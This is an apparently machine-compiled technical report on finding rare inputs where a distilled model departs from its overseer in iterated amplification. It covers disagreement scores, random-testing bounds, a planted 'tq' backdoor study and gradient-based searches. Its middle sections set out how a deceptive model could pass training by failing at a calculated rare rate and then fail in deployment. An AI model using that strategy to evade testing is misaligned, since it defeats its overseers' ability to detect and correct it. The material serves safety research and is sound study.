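# Using a model's internals to find rare inputs on which a distilled model departs from its overseer

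## Amplification, distillation and the problem of rare failures

Distillation trains a fast machine-learning model, called the distilled model or student, to give the same answers as a trusted but slow overseer. The overseer can be a person, a person working with AI assistants, or a larger neural network (called the "teacher"). Developers collect many of the overseer's answers as training examples. Training then adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its answers on those examples come close to the overseer's.

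A student may agree with its overseer on every input tested and still go wrong on rare ones. A departure is an input on which the student's output differs from the overseer's by more than a stated tolerance (setting the tolerance is a problem in itself), or in a way that the overseer would reject. A trigger is the property of the input that causes this behaviour. Engineers can look for departures with black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs, or with white-box methods, which also use the weights, the activations (the intermediate values that the network computes on a given input) and the gradients (which measure how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output).

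Asking the overseer every time would avoid the student's errors, but it is impractical. Daniel Ziegler, who led work on adversarial training at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that trustworthy oversight may take many runs of an AI system, or the time of many people, which is too much for each decision in everyday use. The student therefore has to act alone, and where a few bad actions could do irreversible harm, it has to be right very nearly every time.

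### One round of the loop

The problem is worst when the overseer is partly made of earlier students. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed such a scheme, called iterated amplification, for tasks too large for one person to perform or judge, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network.

Suppose a person, H, is asked to identify the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. H need not read the whole document. H can ask a copy of the current model X a narrower question, such as which components have no backup, read the answer, and ask another. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question. This process is called amplification, and H and the copies of X together form the overseer, written Amplify^H(X). In the next step, distillation, the developers train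 X on the original questions and final answers so that it learns to answer directly, without subquestions. The new X is somewhat better than the old one, so H and copies of the new X form a better overseer, and the process repeats. At the start, X answers at random and H has to answer without useful help, so X first learns whatever a person can answer unaided.

To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate H by choosing subquestions and combining the answers. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a directed graph of 64 vertices, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, while ordinary supervised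 learning needed tens of millions of solved questions. The paper acknowledges that the experiments don't show whether people can break up messy real tasks in the same way.

Christiano and colleagues expect the student to reach its answers by its own method rather than the overseer's, perhaps through shortcuts that treat a question as a whole. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the ideal end point of the loop as an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Training reaches that point only if the student predicts the overseer perfectly on all possible inputs, which would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time. With finite amounts of these, the student may depart from the overseer on some inputs.

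Distillation is sometimes attractive because the student may not copy everything about its teacher. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers training a weak, presumably harmless model on the recorded work of a strong model that its developers suspect of harmful aims, in the hope of copying the abilities without the aims. The plan makes sense only if a student can match its teacher on the training examples and differ from it elsewhere, which is a danger when the teacher is a trustworthy overseer.

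### What a low average loss leaves open

Training minimises the student's average loss, L = Σ D(x)ℓ(x), where D(x) is the probability of input x in training and ℓ(x) is 0 if the student agrees with the overseer on x and 1 if it departs. For a set of inputs with total probability q, this average implies only that the average loss on the set is at most L/q.

If a very good student has L equal to one in ten thousand, and a set of inputs makes up one part in 10⁸ of the distribution, the guarantee is that the loss on that set stays below 10,000. The loss can never exceed 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out, and the student could depart from the overseer on every input in the set. Training also has little chance of correcting this, because ten million random examples have only about a 10% chance of including even one member of the set.

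Rare failures may be tolerable in a single round, but over several rounds the student's errors feed into the next overseer. Suppose the overseer consults ten copies of the student, each copy fails independently with probability 10⁻⁸, and one bad subanswer spoils the final answer. The overseer then fails about ten times as often as the student did, and the next student learns from that overseer. If this repeats each round, the failure rate reaches about 1% after six rounds and passes 60% after eight.

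That model is crude. H may notice a bad subanswer and discard it, which would slow or stop the growth. But subquestions differ from the questions people start with, so a trigger that is rare among the original questions may be common among the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues therefore require that the training distribution cover every subquestion the overseer will ask.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the loop as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])) and describes how errors can get past H, the human overseer. On a large problem, H relies on helpers, which are copies of A[n], to summarise the evidence and predict what each policy would lead to. A bias that all the helpers share can therefore determine H's decision even if they don't coordinate, and H has only the helpers to check their work. The paper says only that distillation may introduce small amounts of noise and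 error. This seems to understate the problem, because a small average error can hide rare, large ones. In *Prize for probable problems*, Paul Christiano's list of obstacles that might make his approach fail includes errors that amplification makes larger and that are hard to control.

### The arithmetic of random testing

Suppose a student departs from its overseer on one input in 10⁸. Its developers draw a million inputs at random and compare the two models' answers. The chance that they find any departures is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000, or about 1%, so they will almost certainly see a perfect score. When the student is then deployed on a billion inputs, it departs from the overseer on about ten of them.

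The developers do not know the true failure rate, but they can use tests to bound it. If the rate were p, the chance of no failures in n tests would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. A million clean tests therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 3 in a million, and at that rate a billion uses would bring about 3,000 departures. Lowering the bound to one in 10⁸ takes 300 million clean tests. The overseer, who is assumed to be slow, must judge each one, which would take about 2,400 working years at a minute per verdict.

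Hubinger has a Bayesian version of the calculation, which gives the chance of any failure at all in deployment. Write p now for the probability that the student behaves acceptably at a single step. The steps are independent and share the same p, deployment draws its inputs from the same distribution as training, and before any evidence comes in every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n clean training steps, Bayes' rule gives p the density (n + 1)pⁿ. The chance that m deployment steps are all clean is the average of pᵐ under that density:

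∫₀¹ pᵐ (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(m + n + 1)

The chance of at least one failure is the remainder, m/(m + n + 1). The table shows both calculations for a deployment of a billion uses.

| Clean tests or training steps (n) | Chance that n tests would have met a 1-in-10⁸ departure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | m/(m + n + 1) for m = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1% | 3 in 10⁶ | 99.9% |
| 10⁸ | 63% | 3 in 10⁸ | 91% |
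| 10⁹ | over 99.99% | 3 in 10⁹ | 50% |
| 10¹¹ | practically 100% | 3 in 10¹¹ | 1% |

Reducing the chance of failure to 1% therefore requires a failure-free record about a hundred times as long as the deployment. The risk is lower if the deployment can survive an isolated failure. In Hubinger's numerical experiments, when it took d failures to do the damage, the risk was roughly the original probability raised to the power d. If it takes two failures, a 1% risk falls to 0.01%, but a 99.9% risk only falls to about 99.8%.

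The result of this formula depends heavily on the uniform prior, which treats a student that fails half the time as just as likely as one that almost never fails. Most developers would start with a prior that favors lower failure rates, but they would need to justify it with something other than the tests. Evidence from the student's weights and activations is one candidate. The formula also assumes that deployment looks like training, which is harder to fix.

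### Rare inputs and rare samples

Many models, including language models, choose their outputs partly at random, so the same input can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. If π(x) is the chance that a single run on x goes wrong, and D is the input distribution, the overall failure rate is Σ D(x)π(x). A rate of 10⁻⁸ can arise in different ways. The student might fail every time on one input in 10⁸ and never on the rest, which is rarity over inputs. It might also fail once in 10⁸ runs on every input, which is rarity over repeated samples. We can't distinguish these two students with a million random tests of one run each.

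The two kinds of rare failure otherwise differ in how they can be detected and whether redundancy helps. When the rarity lies in the inputs, a single run exposes the failure once somebody has the right input, so the difficulty is finding that input. When it lies in the sampling, the task is to estimate a very small probability, since there is no special input to find. Christiano has proposed putting each decision to three copies of a model and letting them vote. If each copy fails independently once in 10⁸ runs, two of the three fail together about three times in 10¹⁶. The proposal requires that sound copies can recognise each other's answers as sound even when the answers differ. Voting doesn't help when a particular input triggers the failure, because all three copies see the same input and fail on it together.

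The m/(m + n + 1) formula does not cover a shift in the inputs after testing. A student that misbehaves whenever a document is dated 2030 will show no failures in tests on documents from 2026, however many its developers run, but will fail constantly four years later.

Ziegler drew a similar distinction when he told Filan how a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training in order to pursue some other aim afterwards, might escape notice. It could wait for a clear sign that training is over. If it could not tell training from deployment, it could fail at random, rarely enough to get through training but often enough to fail eventually in deployment, where it would be used much more. Hubinger worked out the best failure rate for such a model. If p is the chance that the model behaves well on a single run, n the number of training steps and m the number of uses in deployment, the best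 rate maximises pⁿ(1 − pᵐ), the chance of a clean training run followed by at least one failure in deployment. The maximum lies where pᵐ = n/(m + n), so the chance of at least one failure in deployment is m/(m + n), practically the same figure as before. With a million training steps and a billion uses, the model would fail about seven times in a billion runs, giving it a 99.3% chance of passing training and a 99.9% chance of then failing at least once in use.

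### Malign and benign failures

Some departures are less worrying than others. In a benign failure, the student mishandles an unfamiliar input by mistake, whereas in a malign failure it stays competent but uses its abilities for a harmful end. Christiano hopes to rule out malign failures entirely. He thinks it is neither possible nor necessary to rule out benign failures in the worst case, though they can still be dangerous when a lot depends on one decision.

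The distinction between honest mistakes and working against someone is not always clear. A system that predicts a person's preferences slightly wrongly, and then searches hard for the plan that best satisfies its prediction, has made an honest mistake but may still work skilfully against that person. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, divide the field by stakes instead. The aim is good average performance when no single action could be catastrophic, and avoiding the worst case when one could be.

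Christiano also argues that malign failures should be easier than benign ones to detect from a model's internals. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce the loss, so the network becomes competent only in the parts that do something on the training data. A malign failure needs competence, so it has to use machinery that already runs during training but has not yet been turned to bad use. An inspector could therefore look for that machinery by studying the student on ordinary inputs. But the condition that redirects the machinery may be small and may never hold during training, so an inspector who finds the machinery may still not find the condition.

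An example from the Redwood work shows what internal access might contribute. Somebody who reads the weights might discover that a model misbehaves whenever a standard scrambling function, SHA-256, turns its input into a string that starts with 80 zero bits. Random testing would need about 10²⁴ inputs to meet one such case. (So would ordinary use, which makes this trigger too rare for a deployment of a billion.)

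### Three routes to worst-case performance

Christiano sees three routes to a student that never fails malignly, and expects to need them in combination. Adversarial training searches for inputs on which the student fails, then trains it further on them. The search can always miss something, and one way to strengthen it is to accept a pseudo-input, a description of a class of inputs, when nobody can construct an actual one. Transparency means understanding the student's internal computation well enough to predict when it would fail. Verification aims to produce a certificate, a checkable proof that covers every input in a stated set. This requires an exact definition of bad behaviour and a proof that is feasible for a large network. Christiano considers the difficulty of ensuring good worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI systems built with present methods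 could turn out to be impossible.

Amplification gives him hope. If the overseer is considerably smarter than the student, it can plausibly recognise a malign failure from the input and the student's output. The fairly concrete goal is then a student that never gives an output its overseer would judge catastrophic.

The overseer still needs someone to give it the right input, and it may not stay stronger than the student. Hubinger considers a version of the loop in which the amplified overseer inspects the student each time the model the student imitates changes, so that the overseer is always at least as strong as anything the student has learned to copy. The student may still become stronger than the model it copied by compressing many steps of the overseer's work into a few of its own. Distillation is only worthwhile if some of this compression happens. A deceptive student weaker than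 its overseer might also avoid detection if deception is easier to hide than to find, which Hubinger thinks depends largely on how good the overseer's transparency tools are.

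## What counts as a departure from the overseer

A search for departures needs a score that measures how far the student departs from the overseer on a given input. The search returns the highest-scoring inputs it finds, even if the overseer would not object to the student's behavior on them, so a poor choice of score can waste the effort.

### Scoring a disagreement

A language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each possible output y a probability. Call these probabilities p_O(y|x) for the overseer and p_S(y|x) for the student, where x is the input. The most common way to compare them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

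KL(p_O ‖ p_S) = Σ_y p_O(y|x) ln[p_O(y|x) / p_S(y|x)]

KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It is large when the student gives very little probability to an answer that the overseer often gives. The reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions, is large when the student often gives an answer that the overseer almost never gives, and this is usually more worrying. KL is convenient because distillation often minimises it already, and because it varies smoothly, so gradients can guide the search.

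Total variation distance, TV = ½ Σ_y |p_O(y|x) − p_S(y|x)|, is an alternative that runs from 0 to 1. *TVP* (2026) applies it to speculative decoding, which saves time by having a small model draft tokens that a large model then accepts or replaces. The chance that the large model accepts the next drafted token is exactly 1 − TV.

Top-answer disagreement ignores most of the distribution. It is 1 if the overseer's most probable answer differs from the student's, and 0 otherwise:

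d(x) = 1 if argmax_y p_O(y|x) ≠ argmax_y p_S(y|x), else 0

Checking whether the student's top answer differs from the overseer's suits tasks with a single discrete decision, such as approving a payment. The result is either 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient search can instead use a margin such as ln p_S(b|x) − ln p_S(a|x), where a is the overseer's top answer and b is the student's most probable alternative. The margin becomes positive when the student gives b a higher probability than a.

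The remaining candidate is a checker, which asks whether the overseer would reject what the student produced. Let C(x, y) be 1 if the overseer would reject y as an answer to x, and 0 if not. The score is then

r(x) = Σ_y p_S(y|x) C(x, y)

which is the chance that a single run of the student gives an unacceptable answer. The student may answer in a way that the overseer never would, as long as the overseer would accept it. This makes the checker the closest match to malign failure, since Christiano's hope is that a strong overseer can recognise a catastrophic output when shown one.

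Suppose a company's model decides whether to pay an invoice from an unfamiliar bank account, and the overseer's verdict is not to pay. Here are three ways in which a student might differ:

- Rewording: the overseer writes "Don't pay" 99% of the time and "Do not pay" 1% of the time, and the student does the reverse.
- Near tie: the overseer gives 51% to holding the invoice and 49% to paying it, the student gives 49% and 51%, and the company acts on the more probable answer.
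- Rare payment: the overseer would pay once in a billion runs, and the student pays once in a thousand.

| Difference | KL(p_O ‖ p_S) | TV | Top answer differs | Chance of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 4.5 | 0.98 | Yes | 0 |
| Near tie | 0.0008 | 0.02 | Yes | 100% |
| Rare payment | 0.001 | 0.001 | No | 0.1% |

KL scores the harmless rewording more than 5,000 times higher than the near tie, in which the company pays an invoice it should have held. The near tie is arguably a minor departure, since the overseer was close to undecided. The rare payment is more serious because the overseer is almost certain to hold the money, yet the student sends it once in a thousand runs. Reverse KL raises the rare payment's score only to 0.013, about 350 times lower than the rewording's. Only the checker ranks the three cases in a sensible order.

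Length makes this worse because the KL of a whole answer is the expected sum of the KLs at each token. A long answer with many small changes of phrasing can therefore have a higher KL than a short answer with a disastrous decision. Averaging over tokens instead can hide a serious error in a long answer. If the student drops a "not" and the KL at that token is 4.5, the average over a 400-token answer rises by only about 0.01.

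*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) used these scores to predict how often a draft model's top token differs from that of the large model it serves. Predictions from TV were off by about 4% on average. An estimate based on KL was off by 17% in one setting and 44% in another when calibrated on general text, and by 9% and 12% when calibrated on the task itself.

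Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, tested whether KL identifies the disagreements that matter. They had a 1.7-billion-parameter student solve mathematics problems and substituted the teacher's token at some of the points where the two models' top tokens differed. With about 25 replacements per solution, accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher when they chose points of high KL than when they chose points at random. But all the measured features together barely predicted whether a single replacement would help (0.554, where 0.5 is chance). KL can therefore narrow the search, but it is a weak guide to any one token, and a harmful departure may be a single token.

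Some studies try to get around the wording problem by scoring similarity in meaning, without asking the overseer for a verdict. In *EGAD* (2026), Google's Gemini model rated how similar a student's outputs were in meaning to its teacher's, and the best student scored 76.5. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared the reasoning of students and teachers in two ways, by counting shared phrases and by measuring the similarity of numerical summaries of each text. The two measures correlated at 0.97, which is slightly worrying if a measure of meaning is supposed to ignore phrasing, because texts with opposite meanings can share most of their words, as "pay the invoice" and "do not pay the invoice" do.

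### The overseer as a reference

All of these scores require the overseer's answer or verdict on each input the search considers. A modest search might score 100,000 candidates, which would take one person about ten months of working time at a minute per verdict. The search may have to start again whenever the student changes.

Having a person in the overseer also makes it impossible to compute the full gradient of a disagreement score. That gradient depends on how a small change to the input would alter both answers, which engineers can compute for the student but not for the person. They can instead hold the overseer's answer fixed while they alter the input, which is reasonable if the changes are too small to change the right answer. If the right answer does change, the search may count the student's correct response to the new input as a departure.

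The overseer may also give different decisions when re-run on the same input. Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Semantic Distillation*, measured this in a simulated stock market where 200 language-model agents write analyses and then buy or sell. They distilled the agents into a small network that produces no text, and re-ran the teacher, the agents' original language model, about 20 times on each of 1,998 decisions. The teacher repeated its recorded decision 93.7% of the time when given its original analysis, and 78.6% of the time when it had to write a new one first. If developers compared one run of each model, a student that copied the teacher's probabilities perfectly would therefore appear to depart on about a fifth of decisions.

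Niu and colleagues divide the student's agreement with the teacher by the teacher's agreement with itself. With the recorded analysis, the student matched the teacher on 91.0% of decisions (averaging its accuracy on buys and on sells), which is 97.1% of the teacher's self-agreement. With its own analysis, it matched on 72.5%, which is 92.3% of the teacher's self-agreement in that setting. These ratios overstate the match, because a student that always gave the same answer would get 53.4% and 63.6%. Such ratios can also exceed 100%. If an overseer answers yes on 80% of runs, a fresh run agrees with an earlier one 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a student that always answers yes agrees 80% of the time.

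Averages like these can't show whether the student departs from the overseer on a single suspicious input. To check that, the developers have to run the overseer on it several times and compare the spread of its answers with the student's, which multiplies the computation done by the slowest part of the system.

The most serious difficulty is that the overseer may be wrong. Suppose it makes a mistake on one input in a million and the student departs from the correct answer on one in 100 million. If their errors are independent, about 99% of the disagreements are the overseer's mistakes. A search can raise this proportion because it maximises the sum of the student's true fault and the overseer's error, so inputs with large overseer errors score highly alongside those on which the student really fails.

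Neural network teachers do make such errors. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that on some tasks, teachers gave an incorrect solution a higher probability than a correct solution of the same problem over half the time. Doubling the teacher's size lowered that rate by only a few percentage points. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), which concerns classifiers for the sprays of particles produced in collisions, distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. But on inputs where the teacher was less confident, distillation pulled students towards the teacher's mistakes and a student trained without it could do better, so a departure on such an input may be an improvement.

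These are errors on ordinary inputs. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that errors are far more common when someone deliberately searches for them, and that a moderately resourced attacker can probably exploit any current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task. Its researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games while using less than 14% of KataGo's training computation. They rate the risk for imitation-based amplification and distillation as medium, which they call a subjective judgement. A model in that scheme has an incentive to avoid questions that would make its own copies fail, but it also has unusually good information about its own weaknesses, which makes it more able to exploit them.

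FAR.AI leaves open whether people have comparable weak points, since experiments on people are expensive and nobody can read a brain's weights. The cautious approach is to treat every high-scoring input as a candidate departure and have the overseer check it again, with more time or more assistants. This takes little work if there are few candidates. Rechecking doesn't help if the overseer and the student make the same mistake, because their answers then agree and no disagreement score will flag the input.

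### A learned model of the overseer

The usual substitute is another neural network, Ô, trained on the overseer's recorded answers or verdicts. A version trained on answers can supply p_O for the distance scores, and one trained on verdicts can act as the checker. Ô is fast enough to score many candidates, and gradients pass through it. Because it never has to run in deployment, it can be much larger and slower than the student.

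In iterated amplification, the developers only need to model H, as Christiano and colleagues did, because H's helpers are already networks. But H and the helpers exchange subquestions as text, which is made of discrete tokens, so passing gradients through the whole system takes further work.

Ô has errors of its own. Because TV obeys the triangle inequality, the true distance between student and overseer on an input lies within a band around the measured one:

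TV(S, Ô) − TV(Ô, O) ≤ TV(S, O) ≤ TV(S, Ô) + TV(Ô, O)

If the student and Ô differ by 0.9 on some input, and Ô is within 0.1 of the overseer there, the student differs from the overseer by at least 0.8. If Ô is instead off by 0.9, the student may match the overseer exactly. KL gives no such lower bound because it does not obey the triangle inequality.

Developers know Ô's error only on average, and Ô is itself a distilled model, as unreliable on rare inputs as any other. A search for rare inputs is likely to reach ones where Ô is inaccurate. Engineers who used Ô as the specification for a formal proof would build the same error into the proof.

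Errors that raise a false alarm are easy to correct. If a search scores a million ordinary candidates and Ô wrongly reports a departure on one in 10,000, the real overseer can clear the 100 false alarms in under two hours, and the developers can add its verdicts to Ô's training data. A search that follows gradients through Ô may need many rounds of correction before its top candidates are useful, because it can keep producing inputs on which Ô is wrong.

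Missed departures are worse. If Ô and the student learned from the same examples, they probably have the same gaps. For example, neither was trained on a document dated 2030. If both mishandle one in the same way, their disagreement score will be close to zero, and the search won't send the document to the real overseer, which would have objected. Training Ô on different data, or from a different starting model, should reduce this overlap. Random checks can't show by how much because, as with random tests of the student, the relevant inputs are too rare to turn up reliably in a random sample.

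### How far students differ from their teachers

Researchers call the closeness of a student to its teacher "fidelity", and they usually measure it by averaging top-answer agreement or KL over a test set of ordinary inputs. In the standard early work, *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained image classifiers to copy teachers of exactly the same design, so the students were large enough to match them. On handwritten digits, with enough examples, students agreed with their teachers on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed far lower even after they added artificial images to the training set.

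Stanton and colleagues ruled out the student's size as the main cause of its mismatch with the teacher. They gave more weight to the difficulty of optimisation, since students failed to match the teacher even on the images used for distillation. They also distinguished fidelity to the teacher from accuracy. When teacher and student had the same design, more data brought the student closer to its teacher but made it less accurate, because some of its earlier departures had corrected the teacher's mistakes.

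High agreement can also be misleading, since two accurate models will often agree because both are right. A model with 75% accuracy must agree with a 95% accurate one on at least 70% of inputs, even if the two are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each student with another student distilled from an unrelated teacher.

Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, used a stricter control. He distilled the same small classifier of internet traffic from two equally accurate teachers, then checked whether each copy resembled its own teacher more than the other, after subtracting the preference of a student trained without either. The copies resembled their own teachers more only at a distillation temperature of 4, which flattens the teacher's probabilities so that its less likely answers count for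 more. At temperature 1, which gave the best accuracy, the student picked up nothing measurable that was specific to its teacher. Developers who tune distillation only for accuracy may therefore lose some fidelity to the teacher.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found agreement below 100% in every setting tested, even when students had the same design as their teachers. Ramesh and colleagues distilled language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on two sets of simple arithmetic problems. Small students gave the same final answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher 89.1% of the time on the first set and 94.5% on the second. Students that agreed more with their teachers were not reliably more accurate, and on the second set they tended to be less accurate.

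Li and colleagues measured departures more finely, by comparing the two models' top tokens at 5.24 million positions in the student's own solutions. Before distillation, the top tokens differed at 13.93% of positions. Training resolved 35.5% of these disagreements but created new ones equal to 12.9% of the original number, so the models still differed at roughly 11% of the same positions. The training loss covered only the student's 16 most probable tokens, to save computation. Where the teacher's top token was outside those 16, training resolved only 14.6% of disagreements, compared with 37.0% elsewhere. Distillation of this kind is therefore least effective where the student assigns a very low probability to the teacher's top token.

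Most of the 11% difference in tokens is probably just phrasing. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) calls next-token agreement a local notion of fidelity and compares complete responses instead. Still, if ordinary disagreement is this common, a harmful departure on one input in 10⁸ will be lost among harmless ones unless the score separates the two.

### Backdoor selectivity in distilled language models

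Researchers can get round this by planting a rare behaviour in the teacher, so that they know where to look. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Their trigger was the string "tq", and the behaviour was a fixed refusal of an ordinary request. They wanted to know whether a student distilled from such a teacher refuses on the same inputs as the teacher or on different ones.

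The experiments used three families of models: Qwen2.5 (a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.5-billion-parameter student), Llama 3.2 (3 and 1 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 1 billion). In each family, three teachers were trained with the trigger "tq" at a random place in the instruction and three with it at the end. Each teacher then answered 3,000 prompts, 150 of which (5%) contained the trigger, and a student learned from the teacher's answers and token probabilities.

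The test used 120 new instructions, each in eight versions: one with the trigger, six with other two-letter strings such as "zx" and "qv", and one unchanged. Every model answered each version eight times. Selectivity is the refusal rate with the true trigger minus the average refusal rate with the six control strings:

S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆)/6

A selectivity of 1 means the model refuses on "tq" and never on the other strings. A value near 0 means "tq" has no special effect, either because the model rarely refuses or because it refuses on any odd string. The researchers also trained control students without a teacher, using the same 3,000 prompts. These students learned from human-written answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones.

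| Family and trigger position | Teacher refuses: trigger / controls | Student refuses: trigger / controls | Teacher's S | Student's S | S without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96% / 51% | 16% / 19% | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, end | 99.5% / 99% | 95% / 44% | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random | 99.5% / 38% | 47% / 28% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, end | 100% / 71% | 97% / 6% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
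| Gemma, random | 99.9% / 14% | 79% / 26% | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7% / 13% | 97% / 17% | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The students' boundaries often differ greatly from their teachers'. With a randomly placed trigger, all nine students were less selective than their teachers, but for different reasons. The Qwen backdoor mostly failed to transfer, while the Gemma backdoor transferred and became broader. With the trigger at the end, the Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers. The Qwen teacher refuses on practically any stray pair of letters, while the student does so less than half the time. Testing only "tq" would miss this difference, because the teacher's and student's refusal rates on it are almost identical, at 99.5% and 95%.

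The controls show that much of this behaviour did not come from the teacher. With the trigger at the end, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples almost as well without a teacher as with one. The Qwen student, the smallest, needed the teacher. A Qwen student trained on the teacher's text alone, without its token probabilities, reached a selectivity of 0.40, about three quarters of the way from the no-teacher result to full distillation. Both sets of training data contained the same refusals, so the gain over the no-teacher result must come from the 2,850 clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a related model's prose is easier to learn than human prose and leaves the student more capacity for the few poisoned examples, but they did not test this.

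The trigger's position also mattered. The three Gemma teachers trained with "tq" at the end also refused on 44%, 84% and 89% of inputs where it appeared inside the instruction. Their students refused on only 10% to 14% of those inputs, but on 85% to 88% when the trigger came last. The students had learned the trigger's position from their own training data rather than from the teacher's behaviour.

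The experiment covers only one two-letter string, one refusal and fairly small models. Chat models also refuse readily without a backdoor, so some of the broad refusals may be unrelated to it. The trigger appeared in 5% of the prompts, which is not rare. The researchers also knew what the trigger was, whereas an engineer who suspects a backdoor must usually find the trigger first.

The results still matter for the choice of score, because disagreement scores can't detect a fault that the student has inherited from its teacher. When a Llama teacher refuses on every triggered input and its student refuses on 97% of them, any distance between the two is small, although both are misbehaving. Detecting an inherited fault requires a checker whose verdicts don't come from the teacher.

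They can detect the opposite case, which the study also produced. When Sumit and colleagues removed all triggered prompts from the distillation data, the Qwen and Llama students refused on at most 2.4% of triggered inputs, while their teachers refused on 96% to 100%. Other attackers have designed triggers that transfer even without triggered prompts in the data. Losing the refusals was welcome here, but if the teacher's rare refusal had been a sensible response to a rare and dangerous request, distillation would have removed it just as thoroughly, and tests on ordinary prompts would not have revealed the loss.

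## Constructing inputs with gradients and internal features

Engineers who can compute the gradient of a disagreement score can use it to search for departures instead of waiting for a random test to hit one. They change an ordinary input a little at a time so that the disagreement grows. This is easiest with images, because an image is a list of numbers that can each change by a small amount.

### Following the gradient

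Let s(x) be the disagreement score on input x. It might be the probability that the overseer gives to its top answer minus the probability that the student gives to the same answer. The overseer here is a neural network, or a learned model of a human one. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start from a seed, an ordinary input on which the two models agree.
2. Compute the gradient ∇s(x). It holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the score would rise if that pixel became brighter.
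3. Change every pixel in proportion to its number: x ← x + η∇s(x), where η is the step size.
4. Run both models on the new input. Stop if their answers differ, and otherwise go back to step 2.

For a two-pixel image with gradient (0.3, −0.1) and η = 2, one step brightens the first pixel by 0.6 and darkens the second by 0.2. The score should rise by about 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2, but the gradient only describes how the score changes near the current input, so a large step can overshoot. Unlike training, the search changes the input and leaves the weights fixed.

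Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, built an early version of this search. They compared networks in groups of three that had separately learned the same task, such as steering a car or detecting malicious PDF files. For one overseer and one student, their objective becomes:

p_O(c|x) − λ₁ p_S(c|x) + λ₂ f_n(x)

Here c is the answer that both models give on the seed, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test has yet activated. The first two terms keep the overseer's answer at c while pushing the student's away from it. The last term steers the search toward inputs that activate new neurons, because a search for disagreement alone may return the same fault many times. Pei and colleagues call the share of neurons that at least one test has activated "neuron coverage".

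Pei and colleagues ran the search on 15 networks with 2,000 seeds each and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, at about one a second on a laptop. One driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a road, but steered right into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy. To keep the pictures realistic, they allowed only certain changes, such as brightening every pixel by the same amount or adding small black rectangles to imitate dirt on the lens.

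On handwritten digits, the coverage term made the inputs found 7% to 30% more varied but reduced their number by 10% to 14%. High coverage is weak evidence that networks agree, though. The ordinary test set of PDF files already activated every neuron in the three PDF networks, and the search still found at least 789 disagreements for each.

Most seeds had a disagreement nearby, so these disagreements were not rare in the sense this report is concerned with. A good student should have far fewer. Pei and colleagues tested how the similarity between two models affects the search. They trained variants of one small digit classifier and counted the steps to the first disagreement with the original, averaged over 100 seeds.

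| How the variant differed from the original | Steps to the first disagreement |
|---|---|
| 1 training image out of 60,000 | none within 1,000 |
| 100 training images | 616 |
| 10,000 training images | 257 |
| 5 passes through the training data | 454 |
| 40 passes through the training data | 210 |
| 1 filter per layer | 70 |
| 4 filters per layer | 19 |

The search therefore slows down as the student becomes more like its overseer, which is the goal of distillation. A student with one departure left may be harder to search than a student with thousands, even if that departure is the dangerous one.

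The choice of score also matters more as the student improves. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) offers some experimental support for the hypothesis that the gradient of KL becomes much smaller than that of the L1 distance (twice the total variation, TV) as a student converges on its teacher. For example, if the overseer gives an answer 50% and the student gives it 50% plus a small gap δ, KL is about 2δ² while TV is δ. At δ = 0.001, KL grows 250 times more slowly than TV as the gap widens. Engineers can compensate with larger steps, but a tiny gradient is easily lost to rounding or outweighed by the other terms of the objective.

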